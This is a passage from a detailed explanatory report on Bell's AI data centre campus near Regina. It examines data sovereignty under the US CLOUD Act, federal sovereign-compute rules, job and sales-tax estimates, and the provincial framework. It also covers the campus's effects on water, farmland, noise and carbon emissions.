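| Where does the data stay (data residency)? | In Canada, if the customer's contract requires it |
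| Whose law applies to the data (data sovereignty)? | Canada's, and for data the tenants hold, probably also that of the United States |

A Canadian customer needs a contract even to keep its data in Canada, because a cloud company with many sites can send a customer's work to whichever one has room. Software control matters because engineers usually manage these machines remotely. Someone in New Jersey could copy a file in Regina, or switch off a customer's service, without anyone entering Bell's building.

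In October 2025, Bibic said that Canada's public and private sectors had a duty "to ensure that no one can turn Canada off", according to Bloomberg's *Bell CEO Says Canada's AI Sovereignty a National Security Issue* (2025). Bell's ownership of the building does not ensure this in phase one. Bell can keep the building running, but the tenants decide whom they serve, and the US government could forbid them to serve certain customers.

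The consultancy Deloitte argues that a sovereign system must be under Canadian control and jurisdiction, but that its parts need not all come from Canadian companies. This standard is sensible because nearly every AI data centre depends on foreign chips. A Canadian operator could meet it while using Nvidia's GPUs, but an American operator would find it much harder to meet.

### What the US CLOUD Act does

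The main legal problem is the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in 2018. The Act added section 2713 to title 18 of the US Code, requiring a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" whether the data is inside or outside the United States. This settled a dispute with Microsoft, which had refused to hand over emails it stored in Ireland, arguing that an American warrant did not apply to data stored abroad.

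The section applies to companies that carry electronic communications or offer computer storage or processing to the public. A cloud company that rents out AI computing fits that description well. The law covers the contents of customers' files and messages, and records about the customers. American investigators still need legal authority. They generally need a warrant for contents, which requires a judge to find probable cause of a crime, but a subpoena can be enough for basic account details.

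Storing data in Canada does not prevent its disclosure, because the order is addressed to the company. If CoreWeave can retrieve a file from Regina, an American court can order it to do so. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, explains in *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty* (Geist, 2026) that the test is whether the company has enough links to the United States for a court to bind it, and whether it controls the records. The test does not depend on who owns the company, so the Act can also reach Canadian companies with American operations.

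That could include Bell, because of its parent's New York share listing and its American business, Ziply Fiber. This isn't certain, because a court would have to look at the particular Bell company involved and its links to the United States. As a landlord, Bell shouldn't have access to the files on its tenants' machines, but if it sold computing services itself, it would have its own data to protect.

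The Act does not require companies to be able to decrypt data, according to the US Justice Department's 2019 guidance. A provider that lacks the key can hand over only encrypted data. A provider can also ask a court to cancel or narrow an order that conflicts with another country's law. The Act creates a specific procedure for this, but only for countries that have an agreement with the United States under the Act. Canada began negotiating one in 2022. Without an agreement, a provider has to rely on a judge's willingness to weigh the two countries' interests.

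According to Geist, the federal Treasury Board, which sets technology rules for the government, has acknowledged that using a Canadian supplier or storing data in Canada does not guarantee protection from foreign courts. The board says the government has full legal control only if it runs a service itself or the provider operates entirely under Canadian jurisdiction.

### A hospital's records at Sherwood

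Suppose a Regina hospital uses an AI program on CoreWeave's machines at Sherwood to summarize patient records. The hospital encrypts the records and sends them over a fibre line. CoreWeave's machines decrypt them, because the chips normally need readable data to do the calculations. The program writes a summary, sends it back, and then either deletes the records or keeps a copy.

| Layer | Who controls it | Which law reaches the records |
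|---|---|---|
| Hospital's own system | The hospital's operator | Canadian law, including Saskatchewan's Health Information Protection Act |
| Fibre line | SaskTel or Bell | Canadian law, though the records are encrypted on the way |
| Building | Bell | Canadian law, but Bell should have no copy to hand over |
| Computers and storage | CoreWeave | Canadian law and the CLOUD Act |
| AI model and application | Whichever supplier the hospital chooses | Canadian law, and the CLOUD Act if a supplier with sufficient US links keeps copies |

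The provincial health law would still apply to the records at Sherwood. It holds the hospital's operator responsible for them and restricts what an outside service provider may do with them, but it cannot cancel an American court order. CoreWeave might have to break either its Canadian obligations or an American order, and its parent company, executives and most of its assets are in the United States.

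An order for a Regina patient's records would be unusual, because American investigators need a reason to want them. The hospital could also reduce the risk a great deal, most simply with a contract that forbids CoreWeave and the software supplier from keeping anything after each summary, since the Act does not require a company to produce records that no longer exist. The hospital could hold the encryption keys for any stored files. Nvidia's recent GPUs can keep data encrypted in memory so that the machine's operator can't easily read it, although the hospital would need to check that CoreWeave had set this up properly.

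Choosing a different operator would also help. Vancouver-based Buzz HPC runs the machines at Bell's site in Merritt, British Columbia, and has agreed to supply computing from there to Cohere. If a hospital used Cohere's models at Merritt, Canadian companies would provide the site, run the machines and supply the models. Their American links could still matter, but an American court would have a weaker claim over them than over CoreWeave.

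### Build here or rent from others

Politicians and Bell argue that Canada needs its own AI infrastructure to avoid depending on other countries. Moe said in Bell's September release that the expansion would keep Canadian data "stored by a Canadian company and protected under Canadian rules". Bibic said it would give governments, businesses and researchers a "secure, sovereign foundation". Carney has also described the project as sovereign. Solomon made the general argument in May, when he said of a Telus project in British Columbia that "Canada cannot compete in the AI economy without the infrastructure to back it up" (Government of Canada, 2026).

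The best argument for Sherwood is that the site will outlast its first tenants. Land, a power connection and a suitable building take years to put together. If American companies pay for them now, a Canadian operator could move in when a lease ends. Canada gets no such option when its companies rent computing in Texas. In an emergency, Canadian authorities would also have more power over machines near Regina than over machines abroad.

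But Canada would be building and renting at the same time, since a Saskatchewan mining company that buys computing from CoreWeave in Regina is still renting from an American company. Moe's description doesn't fit phase one, where American companies will store the data. It would fit the expansion only if Bell or another Canadian company ran the computers.

Bell also has a commercial interest in a broad definition of sovereignty. Hemmadi found that the company had lobbied federal officials on buying policies, including for sovereign AI capacity. A critic quoted in Research Money's *Push for sovereign AI in Canada masks the real issues* blames companies seeking government contracts or subsidies for much of the enthusiasm for sovereign AI. The legal concern is still real, but buyers have good reason to ask what a company means by "sovereign" computing before paying extra for it.

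### How much is the "significant portion"?

In March, Bell said that "a significant portion" of phase one's power would go to sovereign AI computing hardware for government agencies, researchers and businesses. Beveridge objected in Policy Options that no public document specified how large that portion would be, how anyone would track the data, or what "sovereign" required of Bell and its American tenants. He wrote that the word is "just a marketing label" without those definitions.

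In an interview with Bell-owned BNN Bloomberg (2026), Bibic said that Cerebras and CoreWeave had taken all 300 megawatts. He then said that Bell had reserved "a significant amount of compute capacity" for its clients' sovereign needs. These statements are hard to reconcile, because the same megawatt can't power both a tenant's computer and a separate one for Bell's clients.

Bell's clients would probably use the tenants' machines. Bell spokesperson Adam Austen told Hemmadi that Bell could sell some of Cerebras's processing power at Sherwood to governments and businesses. Those clients would have contracts with a Canadian company, but Cerebras would still own the machines and probably control them, so the CLOUD Act problem would remain. On the day of the announcement, Bibic said Bell would put sovereign work in Regina "as sovereign demand scales", according to CTV News. That sounds more like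 a plan to add capacity later than a fixed reserve.

Bell does not appear to have answered Beveridge's objection by defining a sovereign share. In its September release, Bell promises Canadian control and data sovereignty for the expansion but doesn't give a number of megawatts, and its page for residents has no definition either.

Even a small share for Canadian users could be useful. Ten percent of phase one would be 30 megawatts, more than twice the capacity of Bell's Merritt site and enough for about 11,500 accelerators on the earlier assumptions. Bell could settle much of the argument by publishing a minimum share and saying who would own and operate the machines. Beveridge proposes a provincial standard with a minimum share for Canadian users, auditable records of where data goes, and a tier whose operator is outside American corporate jurisdiction. Bell might struggle to qualify for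 that tier because of its American subsidiary, Ziply.

### From the 2024 strategy to the 2026 budget

The federal government has spent two years trying to increase Canada's supply of AI computing power, and its idea of "sovereign" has become stricter. In December 2024, it launched a strategy worth up to $2 billion (Government of Canada, *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity*, 2024). Up to $700 million was for commercial data centres, up to $1 billion for public supercomputing, and up to $300 million to help smaller companies buy computing power.

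Cohere received the first award, $240 million, according to Research Money's *Why sovereign AI must mean more than infrastructure*. Federal money also backed the CoreWeave data centre in Cambridge, where Cohere is the main user. Ottawa was therefore willing to support Canadian AI running on American-owned machines, which is close to what Bell is offering at Sherwood.

The public supercomputer has tighter rules. Canadian entities must own or contractually control its core computing and storage, and Canadian institutions must be in charge, according to a summary on Mondaq. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Program guide* also requires data, operational control and decision-making authority to stay in Canada. Phase one would probably fail the first rule unless a Canadian organization obtained contractual control of some of the machines.

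For large commercial data centres, Ottawa has so far relied mostly on non-binding agreements. It invited proposals in early 2026 and received 160, which together would add 850 megawatts by 2030. In May it said it was advancing work with Telus on a large project in British Columbia, but it had not committed any money. By July this was still the only new development Ottawa had announced plans to back, and Hemmadi reported that competitors were complaining that Telus had not secured all the power it needed. Ottawa has also agreed to invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere, which could make the company a bigger customer for Canadian data centres.

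In June, Carney's government released a broader strategy, "AI for All", which aims to reduce reliance on American technology giants, according to *Canada bids to lead middle powers in AI sovereignty race* (Djuric, 2026). In September, Bell, Google, Meta and 20 others signed a federal accord on responsible data centres, according to *AI giants sign federal pledge that Canadian data centres will bring benefits* (Hemmadi, 2026). *Government of Canada launches Canada's Responsible Data Centre Development Principles* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026) describes commitments on electricity costs, water and local benefits, so Bell's signature gives little indication of who would control data at Sherwood.

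In late November, the government defined "sovereign" more specifically when it expanded the fund for smaller companies from $300 million to $1 billion. The fund had awarded $66 million to 44 projects by May (Government of Canada, 2026). Under the new rules, a sovereign computing provider must be incorporated, owned and controlled in Canada, and must store and process data there (McIntyre, 2026, *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*). The fund covers up to 80% of a customer's eligible costs with such a provider, and up to 50% with a foreign company's Canadian subsidiary. Both previously qualified for 67%.

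The difference is large enough to change what customers buy. At the maximum rates, a startup that needs $100,000 of computing would pay $20,000 with a sovereign provider and $50,000 with CoreWeave's Canadian subsidiary. The sovereign provider could charge up to two and a half times CoreWeave's price before it cost the startup more.

Neither of phase one's tenants meets this definition, so their computing services there would not count as sovereign under the fund's rules. It is less clear whether Cerebras's capacity would count if Bell resold it, because the seller would be Canadian but the machines would not be. The definition applies only to this fund, although a department spokesperson told McIntyre that the principle of Canadian control was consistent across government. Geist thinks the definition is still too weak on data sovereignty, since a provider can meet it and still be under an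 American court's jurisdiction.

### Will Ottawa buy capacity at Sherwood?

The federal government has not announced any commitment to buy computing at Sherwood. However, its 2026 budget, released in November, promises to give Canadian AI companies access to 500 megawatts of sovereign computing through "backstops and offtake agreements". This could help Bell find customers for the expansion. An offtake agreement is a promise to buy a project's output, and a backstop is a guarantee that covers some of the loss if another buyer fails to pay.

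These tools address a problem for smaller companies. Data centre developers need large, reliable customers before lenders will finance construction, and a young Canadian company can rarely offer the same security as a big foreign one. Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister, called this a "chicken-and-egg" problem in his interview for Nichols. If Ottawa grouped several startups together and guaranteed their payments, Bell could treat them as one dependable tenant.

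The details are not final, and Ottawa could spread the 500 megawatts over several projects. Even if all of it went to Sherwood, it would fill only 56% of the expansion. A more realistic share, 100 megawatts, would fill about one new building, which could be enough to start a first stage. Ottawa could make that guarantee conditional on a Canadian company owning and operating the computers.

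## What does Saskatchewan get in return?

Sales tax would probably be the province's biggest gain. Bell estimates that building and equipping the whole campus would bring in about $3 billion of provincial sales tax (PST), most of it on the tenants' computers. Saskatchewan would also get several years of construction work, a few hundred permanent jobs and a head office in Regina. Most of this depends on the expansion, and neither Bell nor the province has published a binding agreement that guarantees any of it.

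### How many jobs?

Bell and the province have published several sets of job estimates. Bell also gives figures for each of its AI sites on a national page, *Building Canada's AI economy*.

| Source | Covers | Construction | Permanent | Additional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell, March | Phase one | At least 800 | At least 80 | As many as 750 |
| Government of Saskatchewan, March | Phase one | More than 800 | At least 80 | About 750 |
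| Bell Canada, national page | Phase one | More than 1,000 | More than 80 | Not given |
| Bell, September release | Full campus | 800 to 1,200 | Up to 600, including management | As many as 3,000 |
| Bell, page for residents | Full campus | Up to 1,200 | 280 to 500, excluding management | Not given |
| Province, September, in paNOW | Full campus | Not given | Up to 500, plus about 100 in management | About 3,000 |

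In March, the province added its three job figures and announced "a minimum of 1630 jobs overall". That total includes 750 additional jobs that Bell had given as a maximum, so it isn't a minimum. Without them, the total is 880, including 800 jobs that end when construction does.

The construction figures are the most reliable, because many of the workers are already there. John Watson, group president of Bell's business and AI division, said in mid-September that about 450 people were on site and that the number would probably reach nearly 1,000 (Cairns, 2026, *Bell touts Saskatchewan AI expansion as jobs, investment grow*). The expansion would quadruple the campus's power but raise the number of construction jobs by only about half, presumably because Bell would put up the buildings a few at a time. Workers would benefit mainly from having jobs that last until 2030 or later. A tradespeople's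 group welcomed the plan for that job security (Brown, 2026, *Tradesperson group calls AI data hub expansion a job security win*), while the NDP urged the government to stop very large data centres altogether.

The estimate of 80 permanent jobs for phase one is also believable. *Opportunity Knocks*, a paper by University of Regina policy researchers Longo and Hurlbert, compares it with an American study that found data centres have 0.15 to 0.35 full-time jobs per megawatt. That would mean 45 to 105 jobs at 300 megawatts and 180 to 420 at 1.2 gigawatts. Bell's range of 280 to 500 for the full campus is a little higher, but it includes the people who would run the gas plant. The same study found that the most automated large sites need only 20 to 30 permanent staff, so the lower half of Bell's range seems the better guide.

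### Can the spin-off estimates be trusted?

The 750 and 3,000 additional jobs are much less certain. Estimates like these count the jobs that a project's spending supports at other companies. Some are at suppliers, such as a firm that services cooling pumps, and economists call these indirect jobs. Others, called induced jobs, are at the shops and restaurants where all these workers spend their pay. The usual method relies on national accounts that record what each industry buys from the others:

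additional jobs = yearly spending × share spent in the province × jobs per dollar of local spending

Bell uses this method for its national totals, with job ratios from Statistics Canada and a Goldman Sachs benchmark for the tenants' hardware. For Sherwood, it cites only "industry research" for the 750 jobs and "precedents in other markets" for the 3,000. Longo and Hurlbert noted in June that nobody had defined or substantiated the 750. The 3,000 estimate is exactly four times as large and is for a campus with exactly four times the power, so Bell probably scaled up the earlier figure. If so, the 3,000 jobs already include the 750.

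BCE's forecasts for phase one allow a rough check, since they imply running costs of about $100 million a year. If Bell spends 60% of that in Saskatchewan and every $1 million supports six jobs, the spending would support 360 additional jobs, about half of Bell's maximum. The tenants' local spending would add some more, but most of their money will go to chips and electricity.

Even a careful estimate of this kind usually overstates the gain in jobs, because it doesn't subtract the jobs the same people would have had anyway. The overstatement is larger while the province has several other large projects under way. An electrician at Sherwood, for example, might otherwise be refurbishing a coal plant or working at the Jansen potash mine.

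### Jobs per dollar and per megawatt

Phase one will cost about $146 million per permanent job, including the tenants' computers. The full campus would cost between $83 million and $179 million per job, depending on whether it had 600 permanent workers or 280. Longo and Hurlbert write that other kinds of economic development create considerably more jobs per dollar.

This comparison is a bit unfair to Bell, because most of the money buys computers made elsewhere and none of it comes from the province. Phase one costs $21 million per permanent job if you count only Bell's own $1.7 billion. Jobs per megawatt is a better measure, since grid power is the scarce resource Saskatchewan is providing. Phase one will have about 0.27 permanent jobs per megawatt.

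Harrison has used a much more flattering number. In August he said the Bell project would create three to five jobs per megawatt, including projected spin-offs, and that this would probably be the benchmark for other data centres, CJME reported. (The station wrote "megawatt hour", but Harrison must have meant megawatts.) Phase one would create 2.8 permanent and spin-off jobs per megawatt, or 5.4 if construction jobs are included. At least nine-tenths of the 2.8 comes from the unsubstantiated estimate of 750 spin-off jobs. Most developers will be able to meet this benchmark if they can supply their own spin-off estimates.

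### Would the province collect $3 billion in PST?

Bell's $3 billion figure is 6% of $50 billion, which would require PST to apply to practically everything. The province seems to have calculated phase one's revenue the same way. Prisciak and Maess reported an estimate of $720 million in provincial revenue, which is exactly 6% of $12 billion. The rough breakdown of the full campus's cost shows where the tax would come from.

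| Part of the full campus | Rough cost | PST at 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants' computers | $40 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment | $6.8 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Gas-fired power plant | $3.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Total | $50 billion | $3.0 billion |

The assumption is mostly reasonable. Saskatchewan charges PST on goods, construction contracts, and equipment that a company buys elsewhere and brings into the province to use. Land is not taxable, but it is a small part of the cost. A bigger uncertainty is how the province would value the processors that Cerebras makes for itself. For example, if Cerebras's machines made up half of phase one's $10 billion of hardware, and their taxable value was half their market price, the province would collect $150 million less than assumed.

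Neither Bell nor the province has announced a PST exemption for the campus. Saskatchewan has a tax credit that in effect refunds the PST on equipment, but only for companies that make or process goods, so AI computing probably wouldn't qualify.

The tenants have a strong reason to ask for an exemption, though. Many American states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. Alberta doesn't tax it through sales or property taxes, according to Mondaq's *Alberta confirms new AI data centre levy*, so the province chose a 2% levy on hardware instead. Companies will be able to deduct the full levy from their provincial corporate income tax, according to Rural Municipalities of Alberta's *Data Centre Levy Announcement*. A tenant with $10 billion of computers would owe $600 million in PST near Regina, so an exemption could easily become part of the negotiations over the expansion. Bell's promise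 to pay "all applicable PST" would still hold if the province exempted the computers, but the $3 billion would fall to about $600 million.

Bell's estimate covers only "the initial build". If the tenants replaced their computers every six years, phase one would bring the province another $600 million each time, or an average of $100 million a year at today's prices. The 80 permanent workers would together earn only about $8 million a year at $100,000 each. Provincial revenue therefore depends far more on the tenants continuing to buy computers than on Bell hiring a few dozen more people.

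### Property tax and subsidies

Bell says it will pay property tax in full but gives no amount. Property tax normally applies to land and buildings, so the tenants' computers would add little to the bill. For scale, a tax of 1% on $1 billion of assessed value would be $10 million a year. Part of any property tax in Saskatchewan goes to schools, and the Rural Municipality of Sherwood would keep the rest. That could be a lot of money for a farming district. The City of Regina, where many of the workers will presumably live, is a separate municipality and can't tax the site.

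Bell also says it has neither requested nor received any subsidy from the province or a municipality. That seems to be true of grants and loans, but the statement doesn't mention federal money. The Logic reported that Bell was seeking public funding in 2025 for its AI data centres in British Columbia, although Bibic said the company would build them regardless. The statement also wouldn't necessarily rule out a discount on electricity.

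### The head office and local partners

The province expects the head office to bring about 100 management positions, compared with 80 permanent jobs in phase one's data halls. Watson told Cairns that much of Bell AI Fabric's work would take place in Regina as the business expands. Jobs serving sites across Canada would depend less on the two tenants at Sherwood. But Bell AI Fabric is less than two years old, and Bell hasn't announced an opening date for the office or said which executives would move.

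Local manufacturers have already benefited. Prairie Steel, in Clavet near Saskatoon, spent $20 million on new equipment to supply the project, Watson told reporters in August. Each of the four data halls needs 1.2 million pounds of structural material, and the Clavet plant does 70% of the manufacturing work. The four halls need only about 2,200 tonnes in total, so the company will probably need more orders to recover that investment. The expansion would be an obvious source of those orders.

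The other partnerships are at an earlier stage:

- SaskTel, besides providing fibre, plans to sell AI products with Bell to its own customers, according to Wealth Professional. The two companies haven't said how they would split the income.
- The University of Regina and Saskatchewan Polytechnic could get research projects, internships and apprenticeships. In June, Longo and Hurlbert described the agreements as still under negotiation, with no public details on funding or scope.
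- George Gordon First Nation has signed a memorandum with Bell on procurement and workforce development. A joint committee of Bell and the First Nation's development company held its first meeting in April, according to Bell Canada, and is also working on education partnerships.

Longo and Hurlbert ask what university researchers would gain from a nearby data centre that they couldn't get through a cloud computing contract. A researcher in Regina has no more right to use CoreWeave's chips than one in Halifax. A guaranteed number of free computing hours would be worth more to the university than having the data centre nearby. Location does matter for waste heat, which only neighbours can use. Bell said in March that it was in "advanced discussions" about piping heat to nearby campuses and to a George Gordon development just north of the site.

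### What the August framework requires

The province says its framework of 27 August will ensure that new data centres bring "meaningful benefits to Saskatchewan residents and businesses". These benefits are local jobs, local partnerships and significant investment, with priority for Saskatchewan labour and products. The law firm Blakes points out that the framework sets no minimum for any of these. It is also unclear whether Canadian ownership is required or just preferred. The province encourages Indigenous partnerships or equity but doesn't require them, according to Lexpert's *Saskatchewan’s data centre framework aims to support Canadian data and AI sovereignty*.

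Although phase one is exempt from the framework, Harrison said the province already had the guidelines in mind when it dealt with Bell, CKOM reported. Brittney Senger, the NDP's AI critic, asked where the transparency and accountability had been in that case. The province says it has approved the expansion under the framework, but the framework doesn't specify a number of jobs, so that approval can't force Bell to create a particular number.

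The framework is mainly a way to screen proposals. A provincial intake office judges each one on its merits, and the province can turn a developer away or withhold SaskPower's consent for a private power plant. The province has described no penalty for a company that is accepted and then hires fewer people than it promised. To enforce such a promise, the province would need to put it in a contract or a permit. Ontario plans to give its rules more legal force. Large data centres there will need approval under a regulation before they can connect to the grid, and Ontario will favour those that directly benefit their host communities, according to the Government of Ontario (2026).

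### Beveridge's six rules and the Jansen mine

Before the August framework came out, Beveridge argued in Policy Options that Saskatchewan had bargained badly over phase one because it had no standing rules for such deals. He proposed six rules, which the table compares with the framework and with what Bell and the province have said about their September memorandum.

| Beveridge's proposal | August framework | September memorandum |
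|---|---|---|
| Price power at its scarcity value, for example by having companies bid for it | No, but new data centres must supply their own | No, but Bell would supply the extra power |
| Make companies' promises binding, with penalties | No | No, it is non-binding |
| Define data sovereignty in law | Names it as a principle, without a legal standard | Bell commits to it, without a legal standard |
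| Require Indigenous equity | Encourages it | Mentions Indigenous partners, but no equity |
| Publish the terms of large deals | No | No such commitment |
| Have a legislative committee review deals before signing | No | No |

Neither document fully meets any of the six. They come closest on power, because a developer that pays for its own plant no longer gets scarce grid electricity at the posted rate. Beveridge's example of Indigenous equity is Cedar LNG in British Columbia, where the Haisla Nation owns 50.1%. George Gordon First Nation has no ownership stake in phase one.

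Beveridge uses BHP's Jansen mine as his model for binding promises. He says BHP agreed to binding rules on employment and procurement, a structured Indigenous partnership and a defined royalty regime. For other deals, he recommends measurable job minimums, local content targets and penalties for missing them. He says the province succeeded with BHP because it controlled the power the company needed.

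That explanation is incomplete. Saskatchewan also had less leverage over Bell than over BHP, because BHP needed the province's potash, which it couldn't mine elsewhere, while Bell could have built in another province with spare power. Saskatchewan still had considerable leverage, because Bell chose it mainly for its power. A data centre also has no ore on which to charge a royalty, so PST is the nearest equivalent.

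The province still has leverage over the expansion because Bell's power partner will probably need SaskPower's consent. Binding job targets would be worth having, but the number of jobs is small. A written commitment that the tenants will pay full PST on their computers, including replacements, would protect far more money.

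## What would it do to water, farmland, noise and air?

Carbon dioxide emissions would be by far the campus's biggest environmental effect. The power plants supplying the campus could emit 3 to 5.5 million tonnes a year. The data halls should need very little water, and much of the new farmland could stay in crop. Noise is harder to predict, partly because nobody has made clear where the noise limit applies.

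The Rural Municipality of Sherwood attached 16 conditions to its development agreement for phase one, and it can suspend Bell's permit if the company doesn't address off-site harm it causes, 620 CKRM reported. The expansion needs its own agreement, according to Smith, so the same conditions may not apply to it.

### Cooling without evaporation

Many large data centres cool themselves by evaporating water in towers. Each litre that evaporates carries away about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat. If phase one removed 300 megawatts of heat this way, it would evaporate about 450,000 litres an hour, or 11 million litres a day. The full campus would evaporate four times as much.

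Bell's sealed cooling circuit avoids this. The company would truck in the fluid and draw no groundwater for cooling, paNOW reported. The Flatlander's *Regina’s proposed AI data centre may not use water the way people think* says Bell would replace the fluid every ten years, but that would make little difference to its water use. A closed-loop data centre planned in Utah needs about 8 acre-feet (about 10 million litres) for its first fill, according to Iron County. With cooling towers, phase one of Bell's project would evaporate more than that in a single day. Bell's circuit could be larger or smaller than Utah's.

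The online petition *Stop the Bell Fabric AI data centre from being built* says large data centres use around 5 million gallons of water a day, which is plausible for a big site with cooling towers but wrong for this one.

Bell's cooling system saves water but uses more electricity than an evaporative system would. In dry summer weather, evaporation can cool water well below the air temperature, so an evaporative system needs less refrigeration than Bell's on hot afternoons. If phase one's computers produced 231 megawatts of heat on such an afternoon, an air-cooled chiller that moves four units of heat per unit of electricity would use 58 megawatts, while an evaporative system that moves seven would use 33. These efficiencies are illustrative, but a gap of that size would matter because it would come on summer afternoons, when air conditioners are also running.

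Bell compares the campus's remaining water use, in washrooms and kitchens, to that of an office of about 130 people. At the rate Iron County assumes for its project's staff, that would be about 3 million litres a year. Bell expects 280 to 500 workers at the full campus, so the comparison fits phase one better, but even 500 people would use only about 12 million litres a year. Moe's claim that the campus would use less water than a golf course is almost certainly right, since irrigating a course can take tens of millions of litres in a dry summer. His comparison with a hockey rink is less certain because the two amounts are much closer.

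### Wells, piles and spills

The families next door worry more about contamination than about how much water Bell uses. Many have wells that tap the aquifer, a layer of water-bearing ground, below the site. The Flatlander reported that they feared deep concrete piles would pierce the soil protecting the aquifer and let pollutants in. They also worried about seepage from the site's planned wastewater lagoon.

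Bell agreed to test nearby wells before construction, keep monitoring them, and repair any damage or supply replacement water. It also tested pile depths to avoid reaching the aquifer. Baxtel lists groundwater testing within 1.6 kilometres as a condition of approval. At the April council meeting, Dan Rink agreed to add two more wells at the landowners' request, Global News reported. If something goes wrong, the municipality can stop construction, pay for repairs from Bell's security deposit, or do the work itself and charge Bell.

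These are good protections on paper. The baseline tests matter most, because without them a family with a bad well could not show that its water used to be good. The piles are now in the ground, so the monitoring results would be the best evidence of whether the piles did any harm. Bamhour (2026) reported in *Sask. First Nation says Bell AI data centre answers fall short* that Standing Buffalo Dakota First Nation had asked for the underlying technical reports and had not received everything it needed. Bell told the First Nation that the facility doesn't draw from the aquifer or discharge into it, but that statement doesn't cover leaks.

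The cooling fluid is the most obvious thing that could leak. Bell describes the fluid for a data centre it has proposed in British Columbia as purified water with non-toxic glycol (a kind of antifreeze) and corrosion inhibitors. If Sherwood uses something similar, a small spill would be fairly easy to clean up. A large one could still damage a creek, because bacteria use up the oxygen in the water as they break glycol down. Bell would also have to dispose of a lot of old coolant when it replaced the fluid.

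Rain is a more routine problem. A 50-millimetre storm would drop about 2.3 million litres on phase one's 501,000 square feet of buildings, and little of it would soak in where it fell. Bell therefore has to keep runoff at or below its pre-construction level, using a drainage plan sealed by a licensed engineer. Ponds will hold the water and release it slowly towards Wascana Creek. The provincial Water Security Agency also has to approve the water, wastewater and drainage plans, according to CJME.

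### The power plants need water too

The opinion article *Data centres may consume far more water than developers are suggesting* (Shomachuk, 2026) points out that most of SaskPower's capacity burns fossil fuels. Steam power plants usually need cooling water, and coal plants commonly evaporate one to two litres per kilowatt-hour. If coal supplied 24% of phase one's electricity, the same as its share of SaskPower's mix, the plants would evaporate roughly half a billion to a billion litres a year to power the campus, hundreds of times what its washrooms and kitchens would use.

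The new gas plant's water use would depend on its design. A combined-cycle plant with cooling towers typically evaporates about 0.75 litres per kilowatt-hour, so 900 megawatts at full load would take about 6 billion litres a year. Air-cooled condensers would reduce that to a tiny fraction but make the plant somewhat less efficient. Simple-cycle turbines also need little water because they have no steam to condense. Bell hasn't said which design it would use. "No water for cooling" fairly describes the data halls, but whether it applies to the whole project won't be known until Bell's partner chooses a cooling system for the plant.

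### Farmland

*Bell's Massive AI Data Centre Expansion Clears Key Vote Near Regina* (Blake, 2026) reported that the expansion would take 895 acres, which the municipality has rezoned from agricultural to light industrial. With phase one, the project would cover 1,055 acres, less than the average Saskatchewan farm. The province has about 60 million acres of farmland, so the loss would hardly affect its food production, although the clay around Regina is among the province's better soils. Petitioners want the land kept for farming.

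Bell says a large portion of the expansion land will stay in crop production. Under the purchase agreements, the families sell the land to Bell and then rent it back to farm. They also get a first right of refusal, which normally means the first chance to match another party's offer. Bell doesn't specify on its page for residents whether this right covers a later sale, a new lease or both.

The leaseback is a private contract, so the families can enforce it but the public can't. Bell hasn't published the rent, the length of the lease or how much notice it must give before taking a field back. These terms matter because the land is now zoned for industry. The nine proposed buildings would cover only a small part of it, but a promise to keep the rest in crops would protect much less farmland if Bell can end the lease after one harvest. Even a short lease could suit a family that wants to farm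 for a few more years and then retire.

Crews have put all the topsoil stripped so far into berms (earth banks) around the site. Stripping 15 centimetres from all of phase one would yield nearly 100,000 cubic metres, enough for a gently sloped, 4-metre-high berm along about two sides of the square. This keeps the soil nearby and saves thousands of truck trips. But the soil won't grow crops there, and when piled that deep it gradually loses some of its structure and living organisms. Bell has not promised to return it to the fields.

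### How loud is 70 decibels?

Phase one's conditions require sound tests before and after construction to ensure that noise doesn't exceed 70 decibels, about as loud as a vacuum cleaner. A quiet night in the country is about 30 to 35 decibels. Most people hear an increase of 10 decibels as about twice as loud, so the limit would allow noise roughly ten times as loud as a quiet night.

The published accounts of this condition don't give a measuring point. The executive summary that the municipality released before the vote has a much stricter standard, that sound at the property boundary will "remain consistent with existing ambient conditions", as 620 CKRM reported. Rink went further after the vote and told Global News that Bell would find a way of measuring that satisfied everyone "that there won't be sound beyond the property line". A limit of 70 decibels at the boundary would contradict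 both statements. A limit of 70 decibels beside the machines might not, because sound fades with distance:

level at distance d = level at distance d₀ − 20 × log₁₀(d ÷ d₀)

A chiller that measures 70 decibels at 10 metres would produce about 36 decibels at 500 metres, close to the natural background. But a data centre has many chillers, and a hundred of them would produce about 56 decibels at that distance without berms or enclosures. The site could therefore be noisy even if each machine met its own limit, so neighbours need a limit for the whole campus, measured at their property line. They asked for one before the first rezoning, arguing that even a little noise has a large impact in a quiet rural area.

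Bell plans to limit noise with 4-metre berms, enclosures around loud equipment, and setbacks. The planning documents also include a commitment to use quieter cooling equipment and place it away from neighbouring property. Berms work best when they block the straight line between the machine and the listener. The buildings are about 10 metres high, so a 4-metre berm would do little to reduce noise from any fans on their roofs. It would also reduce a low hum less than a high whine, since low-frequency sound bends over obstacles more easily.

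Doug McKell, who spoke for the neighbours in April, asked Bell to explain in writing how it would measure low-frequency tones, and Rink agreed to address the matter. Ordinary decibel readings give less weight to low frequencies, so a site can pass a test and still keep people awake. The seven neighbouring families had asked for measurable commitments with enforceable penalties, according to Global News' *Bell holds closed-door meeting with Saskatchewan landowners over AI data centre* (2026). The power to suspend the permit gives them part of that, but it will be hard to use without a clear noise limit at a specified location.

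Bell plans to put the 900-megawatt gas plant farther from Regina, so most of its noise would affect other people. Turbines are extremely loud inside, and plants rely on silencers, thick walls and distance to reduce the noise. A large gas plant with good silencing might produce 60 decibels at 120 metres, which would fade to about 40 at 1.2 kilometres. Alberta's utilities regulator generally allows power plants about 40 decibels at night outside rural homes, so a careful design on a large enough site should be able to meet a strict limit. Phase one also includes smaller gas generators. CTV News reported in March that the site plan put "a future natural gas plant" on the western side, away from the berm along the eastern edge.

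### Carbon dioxide

The emissions from the campus's electricity follow from a simple formula:

emissions (tonnes) = electricity (MWh) × tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh

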